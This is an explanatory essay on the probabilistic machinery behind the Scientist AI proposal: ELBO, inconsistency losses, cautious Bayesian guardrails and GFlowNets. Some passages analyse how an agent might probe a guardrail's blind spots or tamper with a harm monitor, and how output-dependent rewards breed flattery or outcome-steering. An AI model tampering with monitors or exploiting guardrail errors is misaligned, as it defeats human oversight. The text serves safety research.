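In the example of New Year's Day in Montreal, the two hypotheses are that it rains on 5% or on 20% of those days. The log-probability of the ten dry days is −1.04.

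| Probability that *q* gives the 5% hypothesis | ELBO | KL divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.37 | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | −1.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.85 | −1.04 | 0.00 |

To amortize the method, developers train a network that takes the data as input and returns *q*, as in a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder produces a compact hidden description of an image, for example, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from that description. Developers usually train both at once, so the ELBO can also rise because the decoder fits the data better. This training yields a single well-fitting decoder and no probabilities for alternative decoders. To get a posterior over theories, developers have to include the theories among the hidden variables.

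The ELBO doesn't reward influence if the data are fixed. The score of each hypothesis the network proposes depends only on the prior, the stored data and *q*, and proposing a hypothesis changes nothing outside the training run. The objective somewhat resembles reinforcement learning because it scores the network on its own proposals.

### When an approximation drops a hypothesis

The two methods use the KL divergence in opposite directions. Both have the same optimum if the network can represent the posterior exactly. Otherwise, the direction determines what kind of error the network makes.

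Suppose a chemist wants to know how much a new additive will heat a sealed vessel. The posterior has two peaks, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. It gives an 80% chance to a rise of about 0 degrees and a 20% chance to a rise of about 10 degrees. A rise of more than 5 degrees will burst the vessel. The network can only output a single bell curve, so it can't reproduce both peaks.

| | Chance of bursting | Chance of a rise between 3 and 7 degrees |
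|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked posterior | 20% | 0.1% |
| Bell curve that minimises KL(posterior ‖ *q*) | 23% | 29% |
| Bell curve that minimises KL(*q* ‖ posterior) | less than 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Training on simulated pairs uses the first direction. One in five simulations with this evidence would end with a rise of about 10 degrees, and a narrow curve centred on 0 would have a log loss of about 51 on each of them. The best single curve is therefore wide, with a mean of 2 degrees and a standard deviation of about 4. It overstates the chance of moderate heating, which the posterior almost rules out, but it still gives a non-negligible probability to a rise of about 10 degrees.

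The ELBO uses the second direction, which penalises *q* for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. A wide curve scores badly because it covers the empty region between the peaks. The best single curve sits on the larger peak and leaves out the other, for a penalty of only −log 0.8, or about 0.22. A guardrail that relied on this curve would approve the additive. Training might not reveal the mistake, because it evaluates only hypotheses drawn from *q*, which would almost never include a rise of 10 degrees.

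A Predictor that answers one true-or-false question at a time is less exposed to this problem. When asked whether the vessel will burst, it can return 0.20 without fitting a curve. The risk is greater for the Explainer, because if it never generates the dangerous explanation, the Predictor's average leaves that explanation out. GFlowNets, which are meant to sample every explanation in proportion to its probability, are one attempt to prevent this.

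### Inconsistency as a loss

In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a third approach, which trains the Predictor by removing inconsistencies among its probability judgements. They cite work by their co-author Oliver Richardson, whose *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022) represents a set of beliefs as a graph. Each arrow carries a probability judgement, such as the chance of rain given a certain wind, and a number *β* for the modeller's confidence in it. The judgements may contradict one another.

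To measure the contradiction, one looks for the single joint distribution *μ* that fits all of them as well as possible. The inconsistency is the misfit that remains:

Inconsistency = min over *μ* of Σ *β* × 𝔼[KL(*μ*(*Y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*Y* | *x*))],

where the sum runs over the judgements *p* and the average is over values of *x* drawn from *μ*. The inconsistency is zero if some joint distribution agrees with everything.

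For example, suppose a predictor gives rain in Montreal a probability of 0.20 when asked directly, but its answers about the two hypotheses imply 0.07. If it holds all these judgements with confidence 1, the best compromise puts the chance of rain at about 0.12, and the inconsistency is about 0.04. Training could reduce the inconsistency to zero by lowering the direct answer to 0.07. This method uses no label for rain, so it can apply to questions that no observation will ever settle.

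Richardson shows that several familiar losses are special cases:

| Beliefs held together | Their inconsistency |
|---|---|
| A forecast *p*, and the certain observation *x* | −log *p*(*x*), the log loss |
| A distribution *p* with complete certainty, and *q* with confidence *β* | *β* × KL(*p* ‖ *q*) |
| A model of data and hidden causes, the observed data, and a firmly held *q* over the causes | the negative of the ELBO |

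The ELBO is a lower bound on log *P*(*D*) because adding a belief can never make a set of beliefs more consistent. The model and the data alone have an inconsistency of −log *P*(*D*). With *q* added, the inconsistency is −ELBO, which must be at least as large.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The predictor in the example could also remove the contradiction by becoming more confident that rain is common, which would make its direct answer of 0.20 look right. The confidences determine which judgement changes, so the observations and the prior need higher confidences than the network's own answers. Finding the best joint distribution over a large set of variables is also a hard inference problem, so a practical version would probably have to check small groups of related judgements at a time. Richardson's theorems concern what the measure means, and don't establish that training a large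 network on it would work.

### What Requirement 3.34 leaves open

The Scientist AI paper doesn't choose among these approaches. Under Requirement 3.34, the training objective *J* must never be negative, and must be zero only at the posterior *P*ₙ for the fixed dataset:

*J*(*P*ₙ) = 0, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every other predictor *Q*.

This requirement specifies the minimiser of the objective but not the objective itself. Many formulas satisfy it, including the average squared difference between *Q* and *P*ₙ over all questions, but computing that average requires already knowing *P*ₙ. The requirement rules out objectives that measure only consistency, because any coherent set of probabilities has zero inconsistency. A consistency measure qualifies only if it also makes the Predictor's probabilities depend on the data and the prior.

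Objectives with the same minimiser can also lead to different errors in a network that hasn't reached it. Suppose that an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the network reports 1 in a million. The error adds about 0.00036 to the network's expected log loss but only about 0.00000001 to its expected Brier score. Log loss therefore penalises the mistake far more, though even that penalty is small when averaged with the losses on all the other questions. Bengio and colleagues partly address this in Requirement 5.17, which requires questions used by the guardrail to carry a non-negligible share of the training weight. They leave the size of that share to the designers.

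The coin recipe gives the network a small dataset as input, so it can't be applied directly to Scientist AI, whose dataset would be a large part of recorded human knowledge. Developers cannot simulate millions of alternative versions of that dataset, so they would have to keep the one real dataset and train the network to answer many questions about it. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, the world model first produces theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and the inference machine then trains on data simulated from those theories. For the coin, this means drawing biases in proportion to their posterior probability after 7 heads in 10 flips, and simulating only the next flip. Two thirds of the labels would be heads, so log loss would again train the network to output 0.667. The second step is straightforward, but it depends on the first step sampling theories in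 the right proportions.

### Where a well-trained network can still be wrong

A network can reach the lowest possible training loss and still be wrong about the world, because its answers depend on the simulator's prior. Suppose the network trained on a flat prior meets coins from a real mint, which are nearly all close to fair. If a prior equivalent to having already seen 50 heads and 50 tails describes them well, the right answer after 7 heads in 10 flips is 57/110, or 0.52, but the network still reports 0.67. More simulations wouldn't help, since they would all come from the same wrong prior. More flips would shrink the error, since after 700 heads in 1,000 the flat prior gives 0.70 and the better one gives 0.68. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero is a worse case, because no amount of evidence can raise its probability above zero.

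The truth may also be missing from the set of hypotheses. Suppose that an action causes harm 30% of the time, but the network's prior allows only rates of 10% and 60%. After 300 harmful outcomes in 1,000 trials, the posterior favours the 10% hypothesis by more than ten trillion to one. The network reports a 10% risk with near certainty, and more data only increase that certainty. In general, the posterior settles on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, which need not be the cautious ones.

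Requirement 3.11 in the Scientist AI paper is that the hypotheses include at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that their hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific model. This defense is reasonable but incomplete, because a correct model of the whole world might be enormously long. Their prior makes long models exponentially improbable, so the data would have to overcome a very low starting probability.

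Limited computing power is another source of error. The 2025 proposal says that more computing power "reliably improves accuracy" and calls this a crucial safety property. The 2026 paper treats convergence to the posterior as an assumption, and says that the error rate need not fall steadily when data and computing power are finite. The experiments with transformers fit this more cautious view, since they show good approximations on small problems and growing difficulty on larger ones. Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative safety margins based on the size of the approximation error, but leave measuring that error to future work.

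Unfamiliar questions are probably the hardest case. If the coin network trained on at most 20 flips, its training loss does not measure how well it responds to 200. *Universal priors* investigates the hypothesis that, on inputs longer than those in training, a transformer behaves as if it raised the probability of the data to some power *α*. If *α* is less than 1, the network gives the evidence too little weight. With *α* = 0.1, it would treat 140 heads in 200 flips like 14 in 20 and answer 0.68, close to the correct 0.70. This error would be fairly harmless, but there is no reason to expect errors on natural-language questions to be as mild.

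The Scientist AI paper formally defines caution. A Predictor fails at level *ρ* on a question if its report is within *ρ*/2 of certainty while the posterior is more than *ρ* away from that certainty. With *ρ* = 0.1, a report above 95% is a failure if the posterior is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues show that if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it meets in use, such failures become rare among those questions, but they acknowledge that it may remain overconfident on rare ones. This matters for a guardrail because an agent that proposes actions may search for the questions on which the guardrail is wrong.

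### Acting on a cautious theory

A guardrail that uses only the posterior-weighted average of risk across theories may be unsafe even if the posterior is exact. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.9 and gives an action a 1% chance of causing harm, while another has a posterior probability of 0.1 and gives it a 50% chance. The average risk is 5.9%. If the second theory is true, the average understates the risk by a factor of about eight.

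Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for upper bounds on the risk under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. Because a majority vote can overrule that person, the committee should go by its most pessimistic member, which cannot understate the danger. Some theories are more credible than others, so the method should also account for how well each one fits the data.

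The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, then selects the theory with the largest product. In the example, the products are 0.009 and 0.05, so the rule selects the second theory and reports that theory's 50% risk of harm. If the true theory has a nonzero prior probability, the true chance of harm is provably no higher than the reported one once there are enough data. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

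An agent that learns as it acts changes the data it sees, so independence is unrealistic. The second result drops it. The key step is that the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average as data arrive. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below *δ* times its prior probability. A guardrail can therefore keep a list of plausible theories that very probably includes the true one:

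1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the total for itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Report the highest chance of harm that any theory on the list predicts.

If three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and *α* = 0.05, the list keeps only the first two. If *α* is smaller than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the reported risk is never below the true risk for any action.

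The difficulty is that *α* may have to be extremely small. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and developers accept a 5% chance of failure, *α* must be below 0.00005. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of description, a theory 1,000 bits long has a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and *α* must be smaller still. The list would then contain almost any theory that the data don't flatly contradict, including some that predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, which might avoid the need for one correct theory of everything.

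The rules were tested in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot machines. The machines' average payouts depend on a hidden string of ten bits, with all 1,024 possible strings equally likely. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing high payouts conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games per setting, a very small *α* made the guardrail reject almost every action, resulting in few explosions and little reward. An *α* close to 1 allowed frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the cautious rule performed about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guarantee is informative only when *α* is below roughly 1/1,024, so the game gives little evidence that the cautious rule can be both provably safe and useful.

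The game also shows that small risks add up. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let the agent die often when it allowed a 10% risk per action. Over 25 actions with that risk, the chance of an explosion is about 93%. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be much stricter than the limit for the whole sequence.

Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system *records* harm. As long as the monitor works, both fit the data equally well, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. With a small enough *α*, the list very probably contains both. If the first theory counts tampering with the monitor as harm, a guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper, even though the data contain no examples of tampering. A posterior average could miss that attempt if the second theory had the higher prior probability.

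All of these rules require posterior probabilities for whole theories. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the list of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They suggest training a network to search for cautious theories, which would add more approximation errors.

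## How do GFlowNets sample explanations, and is their reward a goal?

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds objects step by step and samples each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive reward. If the objects are theories and the reward measures how plausible each theory is in light of the data, the network can supply the theories that a Predictor averages over.

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced GFlowNets in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* as a way to propose drug molecules for laboratory tests. (The lead author is Emmanuel Bengio, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-author.) Chemists want a varied batch because the score used to rank candidates only roughly predicts how well they will work, but a method that seeks the highest score tends to return near-copies of one molecule. Similarly, a guardrail needs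 less likely explanations as well as the most likely one.

### Building an explanation step by step

Suppose a lamp doesn't light and the radio on the same circuit is silent. The bulb may have blown, the fuse may have blown, or both. The rewards for these explanations are 6, 3 and 1. A GFlowNet starts with a blank explanation and at each step either adds a cause or stops. Each partial or finished explanation is a state, and adding a cause or stopping is an action. The network can build "both" in two ways, because it can add either cause first.

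The name of the method comes from a picture of water running through pipes. Ten units of water enter at the blank explanation, and each finished explanation drains an amount equal to its reward. Everywhere in between, as much water must flow out as flows in. Suppose that half of the unit for "both" arrives by way of "bulb" and half by way of "fuse". Then 6.5 units must flow from the blank explanation to "bulb" and 3.5 to "fuse". The forward policy, which gives the probability of each action, is the share of a state's water that takes each pipe:

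| State | Action | Flow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Add the bulb | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| Blank | Add the fuse | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Bulb | Stop | 6 | 0.923 |
| Bulb | Add the fuse | 0.5 | 0.077 |
| Fuse | Stop | 3 | 0.857 |
| Fuse | Add the bulb | 0.5 | 0.143 |

A network that follows this policy outputs "bulb" with probability 0.65 × 0.923 = 0.6 and "fuse" with probability 0.35 × 0.857 = 0.3. It outputs "both" with probability 0.65 × 0.077 + 0.35 × 0.143 = 0.1. The probabilities match the rewards, while a system that maximised the reward would output "bulb" every time.

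For each state, the backward policy gives the probability that the network arrived from each possible predecessor. For "both", this is one half for "bulb" and one half for "fuse". Designers may choose the backward policy freely. If they chose one in which "both" is always reached through "bulb", the first step would go to "bulb" with probability 0.7 and "fuse" with probability 0.3, but the finished explanations would still appear 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Once the backward policy is fixed, only one forward policy produces the right proportions.

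### The trajectory-balance loss

Realistic problems have too many states to list, so a neural network has to estimate the flows or the policies. Bengio, Jain and colleagues trained their network to reduce the mismatch between inflow and outflow at each state. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that, with such local losses, an unexpectedly high reward at the end of a long construction takes many updates to influence the early steps.

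Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the two ends of a whole path at once. If the flows are right, every path from the blank state to a finished object with reward *R* satisfies

*Z* × (product of forward probabilities) = *R* × (product of backward probabilities).

Here *Z* is the total reward of all objects, and the network learns it as one extra number. In the lamp example *Z* is 10. On the path that adds the bulb, then the fuse, and then stops, the left side is

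10 × 0.65 × (0.5/6.5) × 1 = 0.5,

where the final 1 is the probability of stopping when there is nothing left to add. The right side is 1 × ½ × 1 = 0.5, so the path balances. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

*L* = (log [*Z* × forward product / (*R* × backward product)])².

Now suppose the network outputs "bulb" every time. With *Z* at 10, the left side for that path is 10 and the right side is 6, so the loss is about 0.26. An update then lowers the probability of "bulb", even though "bulb" has the highest reward. A reward maximiser would never be corrected in this way. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on every path, the network samples objects in exact proportion to their rewards.

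Training paths can come from random exploration or a store of earlier attempts instead of the network's current policy, as long as they eventually cover all the possibilities.

### From rewards to posteriors

Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood (the probability of the data under the hypothesis), so a GFlowNet with this product as its reward samples from the posterior. In the lamp example, a power surge occasionally causes both faults at once, and if the fuse is intact there is a 20% chance that the radio is silent because somebody has switched it off:

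| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blown bulb | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| Tripped fuse | 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The rewards of 6, 3 and 1 are these products multiplied by 1,000, which changes *Z* but not the probabilities. *Z* is the sum over every hypothesis, which makes Bayes' rule hard to apply, but nobody has to calculate it because the network estimates it during training.

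An electrician who wants to know whether the fuse has tripped can draw many explanations from the GFlowNet and count how many include a tripped fuse. About 40% of them will, whereas samples from a reward maximiser would never include one.

### Sampling causal graphs

Researchers have tested GFlowNets as posterior samplers mainly on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others and, in favourable cases, which cause which. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) start with a diagram that has no arrows. At each step their model adds an arrow or stops, and the program blocks any arrow that would create a loop. The reward is the prior probability of the diagram multiplied by the probability of the data given the diagram. This reward splits into one term per variable, and adding an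 arrow changes only the term for the variable it points to, so training takes much less computation.

Five variables allow 29,281 possible diagrams, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. Over 20 simulated problems with 100 observations each, the GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. For 20 variables, the GFlowNet was competitive with two MCMC methods, two variational methods and two methods that repeatedly fit a single diagram to resampled data. For 50 variables, it remained competitive, but its results varied more. Deleu and colleagues say this was partly because the network had not minimized its loss well.

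They also used measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, for which biologists had published a reference diagram. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of the arrows scores 1, the GFlowNet scored 0.541 and the other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. No method did much better than guessing, although the reference diagram may be incomplete. The results improved when the data included experiments in which biologists had disturbed some of the proteins. The GFlowNet then scored 0.700 and an MCMC method 0.665, but the exact posterior scored 0.816, so much of the remaining error came from the approximation rather than the data.

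The GFlowNet was better at sampling a variety of diagrams. On the same proteins, one variational method returned only two different diagrams in 1,000 samples, while the GFlowNet returned many, including some that fit the data equally well.

A diagram alone doesn't show how strongly one variable affects another, so *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) adds a second phase that chooses those strengths once the diagram is complete. On new five-variable problems, the correlation between the estimated and exact probabilities of the arrows was 0.998, compared with 0.819 for the best of the seven other methods. With 20 variables, the new method predicted unseen data better than the other methods tested when the relationships were linear, and about as well when they were not.

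Results on real data were mixed. With 61 genes and 2,628 observations, the GFlowNet predicted unseen data much better than two MCMC methods. With 11 proteins and 4,200 measurements, one of the MCMC methods was slightly better. The GFlowNet also concentrated on a few diagrams and underestimated the probabilities of those it sampled. When Deleu and colleagues reduced the dataset to 100 measurements, the GFlowNet matched the posterior much more closely.

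The 2022 paper reports a similar difficulty with larger datasets and explains why. The probabilities a theory gives to each record are multiplied together, so if one theory gives every record a probability 1% higher than another theory does, it is about 21,000 times as likely after 1,000 records. Adding one arrow can then change the reward enormously, which is hard for the network to fit. Rescaling the log-rewards would make training easier, but it would also change the learned distribution. The difficulty is a serious concern for Scientist AI because its dataset would be very large. The tests in which GFlowNets came closest to the exact posterior used 100 observations.

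### Explanations that the sampler never finds

A GFlowNet samples explanations in the right proportions only if its training covers all of them. Suppose the network in the lamp example starts with the fuse only once in 1,000 attempts. The loss on those paths is large, but training that uses only the network's own samples rarely includes them. Whitammer and colleagues prove that, with such training, minimising trajectory balance is equivalent to minimising KL(*q* ‖ target), as variational inference does. The method then has the same weakness that caused a single bell curve to leave out a 20% chance of a burst vessel.

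Exploration helps, so Bengio, Jain and colleagues replaced 5% of their policy's actions with random ones. In the lamp example, this would start a path with the fuse about once in 40 attempts. On a toy grid with 4,096 cells, their GFlowNet found all 16 separate peaks of reward faster than an MCMC method and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When generating molecules from a space of up to 10¹⁶ states, it found more than 1,500 distinct molecular frameworks with a score above 8, while an MCMC method found fewer than 100.

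Random steps are less useful when a good explanation requires dozens of correct choices in a row. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) partly addresses this by directing more flow through building blocks that several high-reward objects share. This should help find missing explanations that resemble the known ones, but it should help less with explanations that have nothing in common with them.

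Missed explanations are also hard to detect. A common check compares the network's probabilities with the rewards on its own samples, but the two can match perfectly even when the samples leave out a whole family of explanations. Deleu and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their 20-variable approximation as accurate at least around the peaks it captures. Even a perfect sampler would produce an explanation with a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000 only about once in 10,000 draws. A guardrail that averaged over a few hundred explanations would usually miss it, however deadly the action would be if that explanation were true.

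### Rewards that are expensive or wrong

The method needs a reward for every explanation it tries, and calculating the likelihood for that reward often takes a lot of computation. The 2022 method has to average over all possible strengths of the arrows in a diagram, which is practical only for a few simple kinds of model. The 2023 method avoids this average by sampling the strengths too. It can also estimate the log-likelihood from a random batch of records, scaled up to the size of the dataset. For example, if a batch contains 100 of 4,200 records, each one counts 42 times. The estimate is right on average but noisy.

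Sometimes nobody can calculate the reward, so a second network has to estimate it. In the molecule experiments, this network had learned from 300,000 examples to predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Only 233 of those examples scored above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 molecules that the second network scored above 8, and only 39 of them were in the training data. The rest may bind as strongly as predicted, or the second network may have overrated them. A sampler makes such errors worse because it produces overrated objects more often. Researchers often raise the reward to a power to favour the best candidates, which magnifies the errors further. With a power of 16, which some later tests used, a molecule whose score is 10% too high appears about 4.6 times as often as it should.

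Theories written in ordinary language would probably need estimates of this kind too, since no formula gives the probability of a newspaper archive under a theory of economics. If the estimated probability of each record were 1% too high under one theory and correct under another, these errors alone would make the sampler favour the first theory by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 records.

### GFlowNet losses for language models

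Since 2025, several groups have used these losses to train language models. A language model generates text one token at a time from left to right, so only one path leads to each text. Every backward probability is then 1, and trajectory balance compares *Z* times the probability of the text with its reward.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) trains on old samples, so some machines can generate and store answers while another updates the model from the store without waiting for them. The paper reports that this makes training at least four times as fast. *FlowRL* (2025) uses a GFlowNet loss to preserve less common but valid lines of reasoning. On mathematics benchmarks, it reports average improvements of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, both of which maximise reward.

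Learning a separate estimate of *Z* can cause problems at this scale. In *GFlowRL* (2026), it made training unstable and brought almost no benefit, so the paper estimates *Z* from each batch of samples instead. In the developers' own tests, the resulting 14-billion-parameter model reached a competitive-programming rating of 2048, 144 points above a FlowRL model of the same size, and the same recipe also worked on mathematics with a 235-billion-parameter model.

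*GFlowPO* (2026), which uses a GFlowNet to search for good prompts, lists further applications, including filling gaps in text and finding prompts that make a model misbehave. The experiments show that GFlowNet losses can train large language models, but most of them reward correct answers or successful prompts, so they don't show that a language model can sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability.

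The lamp example avoided a problem that returns when explanations are written in language. The network treats "the fuse has tripped" and "a tripped fuse is to blame" as different objects. If each wording receives the full reward for the explanation, an explanation with 50 wordings is 50 times as likely to appear as an equally plausible one with a single wording. Designers would have to divide each explanation's prior among its wordings, which requires recognising when two sentences mean the same thing.

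### The same optimum as entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

It is tempting to argue that GFlowNets are safe because they aren't reinforcement learning. The early papers emphasise the difference: reinforcement learning seeks the highest reward, while a GFlowNet represents the whole distribution. But there is a variant called entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the choices are. Let its reward be the logarithm of the GFlowNet's reward, and compare three ways of choosing an explanation for the dark lamp:

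| Probabilities of bulb, fuse and both | Average log reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.96 | 1.10 | 2.06 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

The GFlowNet's probabilities maximize the total, and the maximum is log *Z*. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the total is the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

The match is less simple when an object can be built in several ways, because the entropy bonus then applies to paths rather than finished objects. Bengio, Jain and colleagues showed that ordinary entropy-regularised learning samples an object in proportion to its reward multiplied by the number of paths to it. "Both" has two paths, so its probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. A diagram with ten arrows can have up to 3,628,800 paths, one for each order of adding the arrows, so larger diagrams would dominate the samples. For some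 time, researchers took this as evidence that the two methods were equivalent only when each object had a single path.

In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023) found a correction that makes GFlowNets and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning equivalent more generally. They add the logarithm of the backward probability to the reward at every step. Each path to "both" then receives an extra log ½, which halves its weight and restores the total of 0.10. They prove that the best policy for this corrected problem is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy. The theorem requires a fixed backward policy, no discounting of later rewards, and an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. It doesn't cover a backward policy learned during training, which is a common choice.

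In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) extend the result to other ways of spreading the reward along a path. They also show that, with the corrected reward, trajectory balance is equivalent to Path Consistency Learning, a 2017 algorithm for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) links GFlowNets to reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus, by evaluating a policy that acts at random.

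Tiapkin and colleagues also applied a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to the corrected problem. It learned faster than several GFlowNet losses on the toy grids when all used the same fixed backward policy, and it found more high-scoring types of molecule. They point out that the earlier comparisons, in which reinforcement learning did badly, had omitted the correction and weighted the entropy bonus differently. Those comparisons are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

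The smaller the weight of the entropy bonus, the more the sampler favours the explanation with the highest reward. If designers halve the weight and adjust the correction to match, the sampler draws explanations in proportion to their squared rewards, with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the weight approaches zero, the probability of "bulb" approaches 1. Since lowering the weight gradually turns a GFlowNet into a reward maximiser, its safety can't rest on the label "not reinforcement learning". When a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, its average update equals that of a policy-gradient method, the family of methods that Treutlein and Hudson warn about.

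### A reward that depends only on the hypothesis and stored data

A better defence starts from what the reward depends on. For a posterior sampler, it is

*R*(*h*) = *P*(*h*) × *P*(*D* | *h*).

The network's actions add arrows or words to a hypothesis in a computer's memory and cannot alter the stored dataset *D*. The score therefore never depends on what people do after reading the hypothesis, as with the ELBO, so the objective passes the checklist for training objectives even though it counts as reinforcement learning.

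Whether this reward is a goal depends on the definition of "goal". Like all training, it pushes the network towards something, but Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness more narrowly, as favouring one of two otherwise equivalent states of the world. If two theories have the same prior probability and fit the past equally well, they receive the same reward, even if one predicts that the mayor will win next year's election and the other predicts that she will lose. The objective therefore favours neither result. In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues use the posterior as their standard of honesty for the related reason that it has no further objective that its answers could serve.

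This defence would apply equally to a system that maximised the same reward. Such a system would have no incentive to blow bulbs, because the fixed dataset keeps it from being rewarded for influencing events. It would always blame the bulb, however, and sampling in proportion to the reward protects against that overconfidence.

### When the reward responds to the output

The mathematics of GFlowNets does not require a fixed dataset. Trajectory balance works with any positive reward, including one that depends on what happens after people read the output.

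Suppose a repair company shows each explanation to the customer and uses the customer's rating as the reward. Customers like to hear that the fault is cheap to fix, so they rate "bulb" 8 and the other two explanations 1 each. The trained network then outputs "bulb" 80% of the time, although its posterior probability is 60%. If the network also chooses the wording, training favours wordings that customers rate highly. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* applies a GFlowNet loss to preference-tuning, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In that task, the loss can reward flattery much as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

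Rewarding accuracy after release also fails. In the crowdfunding example, an expected Brier loss of 0.20 follows a published forecast of 0 or 1, and one of 0.25 follows the honest forecast of 0.5. Let a GFlowNet choose among these three forecasts. Its reward must be positive, so the developers use *e*^(−*β* × Brier loss), where a larger *β* favours accurate forecasts more strongly. With enough published campaigns, trajectory balance leads to these probabilities:

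| *β* | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 0.5 | Forecast of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 100 | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% |

Sampling in proportion to the reward makes the forecaster less extreme than a pure maximiser, but training still favours the forecasts that make campaigns more predictable. Developers who raised *β* to get more accurate forecasts would make the problem worse.

The case is less clear when experiments are run during the search. Bengio, Jain and colleagues tested their sampler over several rounds. In each round, it proposed 200 molecules, a docking simulation scored them in place of a laboratory experiment, and the network that supplied the rewards learned from the results. The sampler can't change how well a given molecule binds to a protein, but its proposals determine which molecules get tested, and so which rewards it will receive later. Training within one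 round doesn't reward this effect, because the rewards stay fixed until the round ends. Comparing samplers by their results over many rounds could reward it.

Experiments on people would lack even the protection in the protein example. If the sampler generated public-health messages and its reward measured how much each message changed readers' behaviour, it would be rewarded for influencing people.

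## Can chain-of-thought reasoning be trained as a latent variable?

A GFlowNet that samples causal diagrams must learn to build an explanation, but a large language model can already write one. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes between a question and its answer, and writing it often makes the answer more accurate. Many datasets pair questions with correct answers, but the reasoning that connects them is hard to collect, so researchers treat the missing chain as a latent variable.

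Suppose that a coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the model has to say what it cost before. The right answer is $100. The model writes one of two chains. In the addition chain, it adds 20% of $80 to $80, which gives $96. In the division chain, it notes that $80 is 80% of the old price and divides by 0.8, which gives $100. The model doesn't always follow its own reasoning, so it sometimes answers $100 after the addition chain and sometimes slips after the division chain:

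| Chain | Probability of writing it | Probability of then answering $100 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Division | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Write *x* for the question, *z* for the chain and *y* for the recorded answer. By the law of total probability,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26.

Dividing each product by 0.26 gives the posterior, the probability of each chain given that the model reached the right answer. The division chain's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.69.

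Training maximises log *p*(*y* | *x*), which is −1.35 here. This is log loss with the sign reversed, so the objective is an ordinary forecasting score for a model that reasons before it answers. Its gradient has a convenient form:

∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) ∇ log *p*(*z*, *y* | *x*).

Training therefore has to find the chains that probably led to the right answer and make them more likely. Sampling from the posterior *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) is difficult because a real model can generate far too many chains to list.

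After training, the sum is easier to approximate by sampling many chains and counting how often each answer appears. Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, would fail here because only about 10 of 40 sampled chains would end in $100. A predictor that has to report probabilities would report the frequencies instead.

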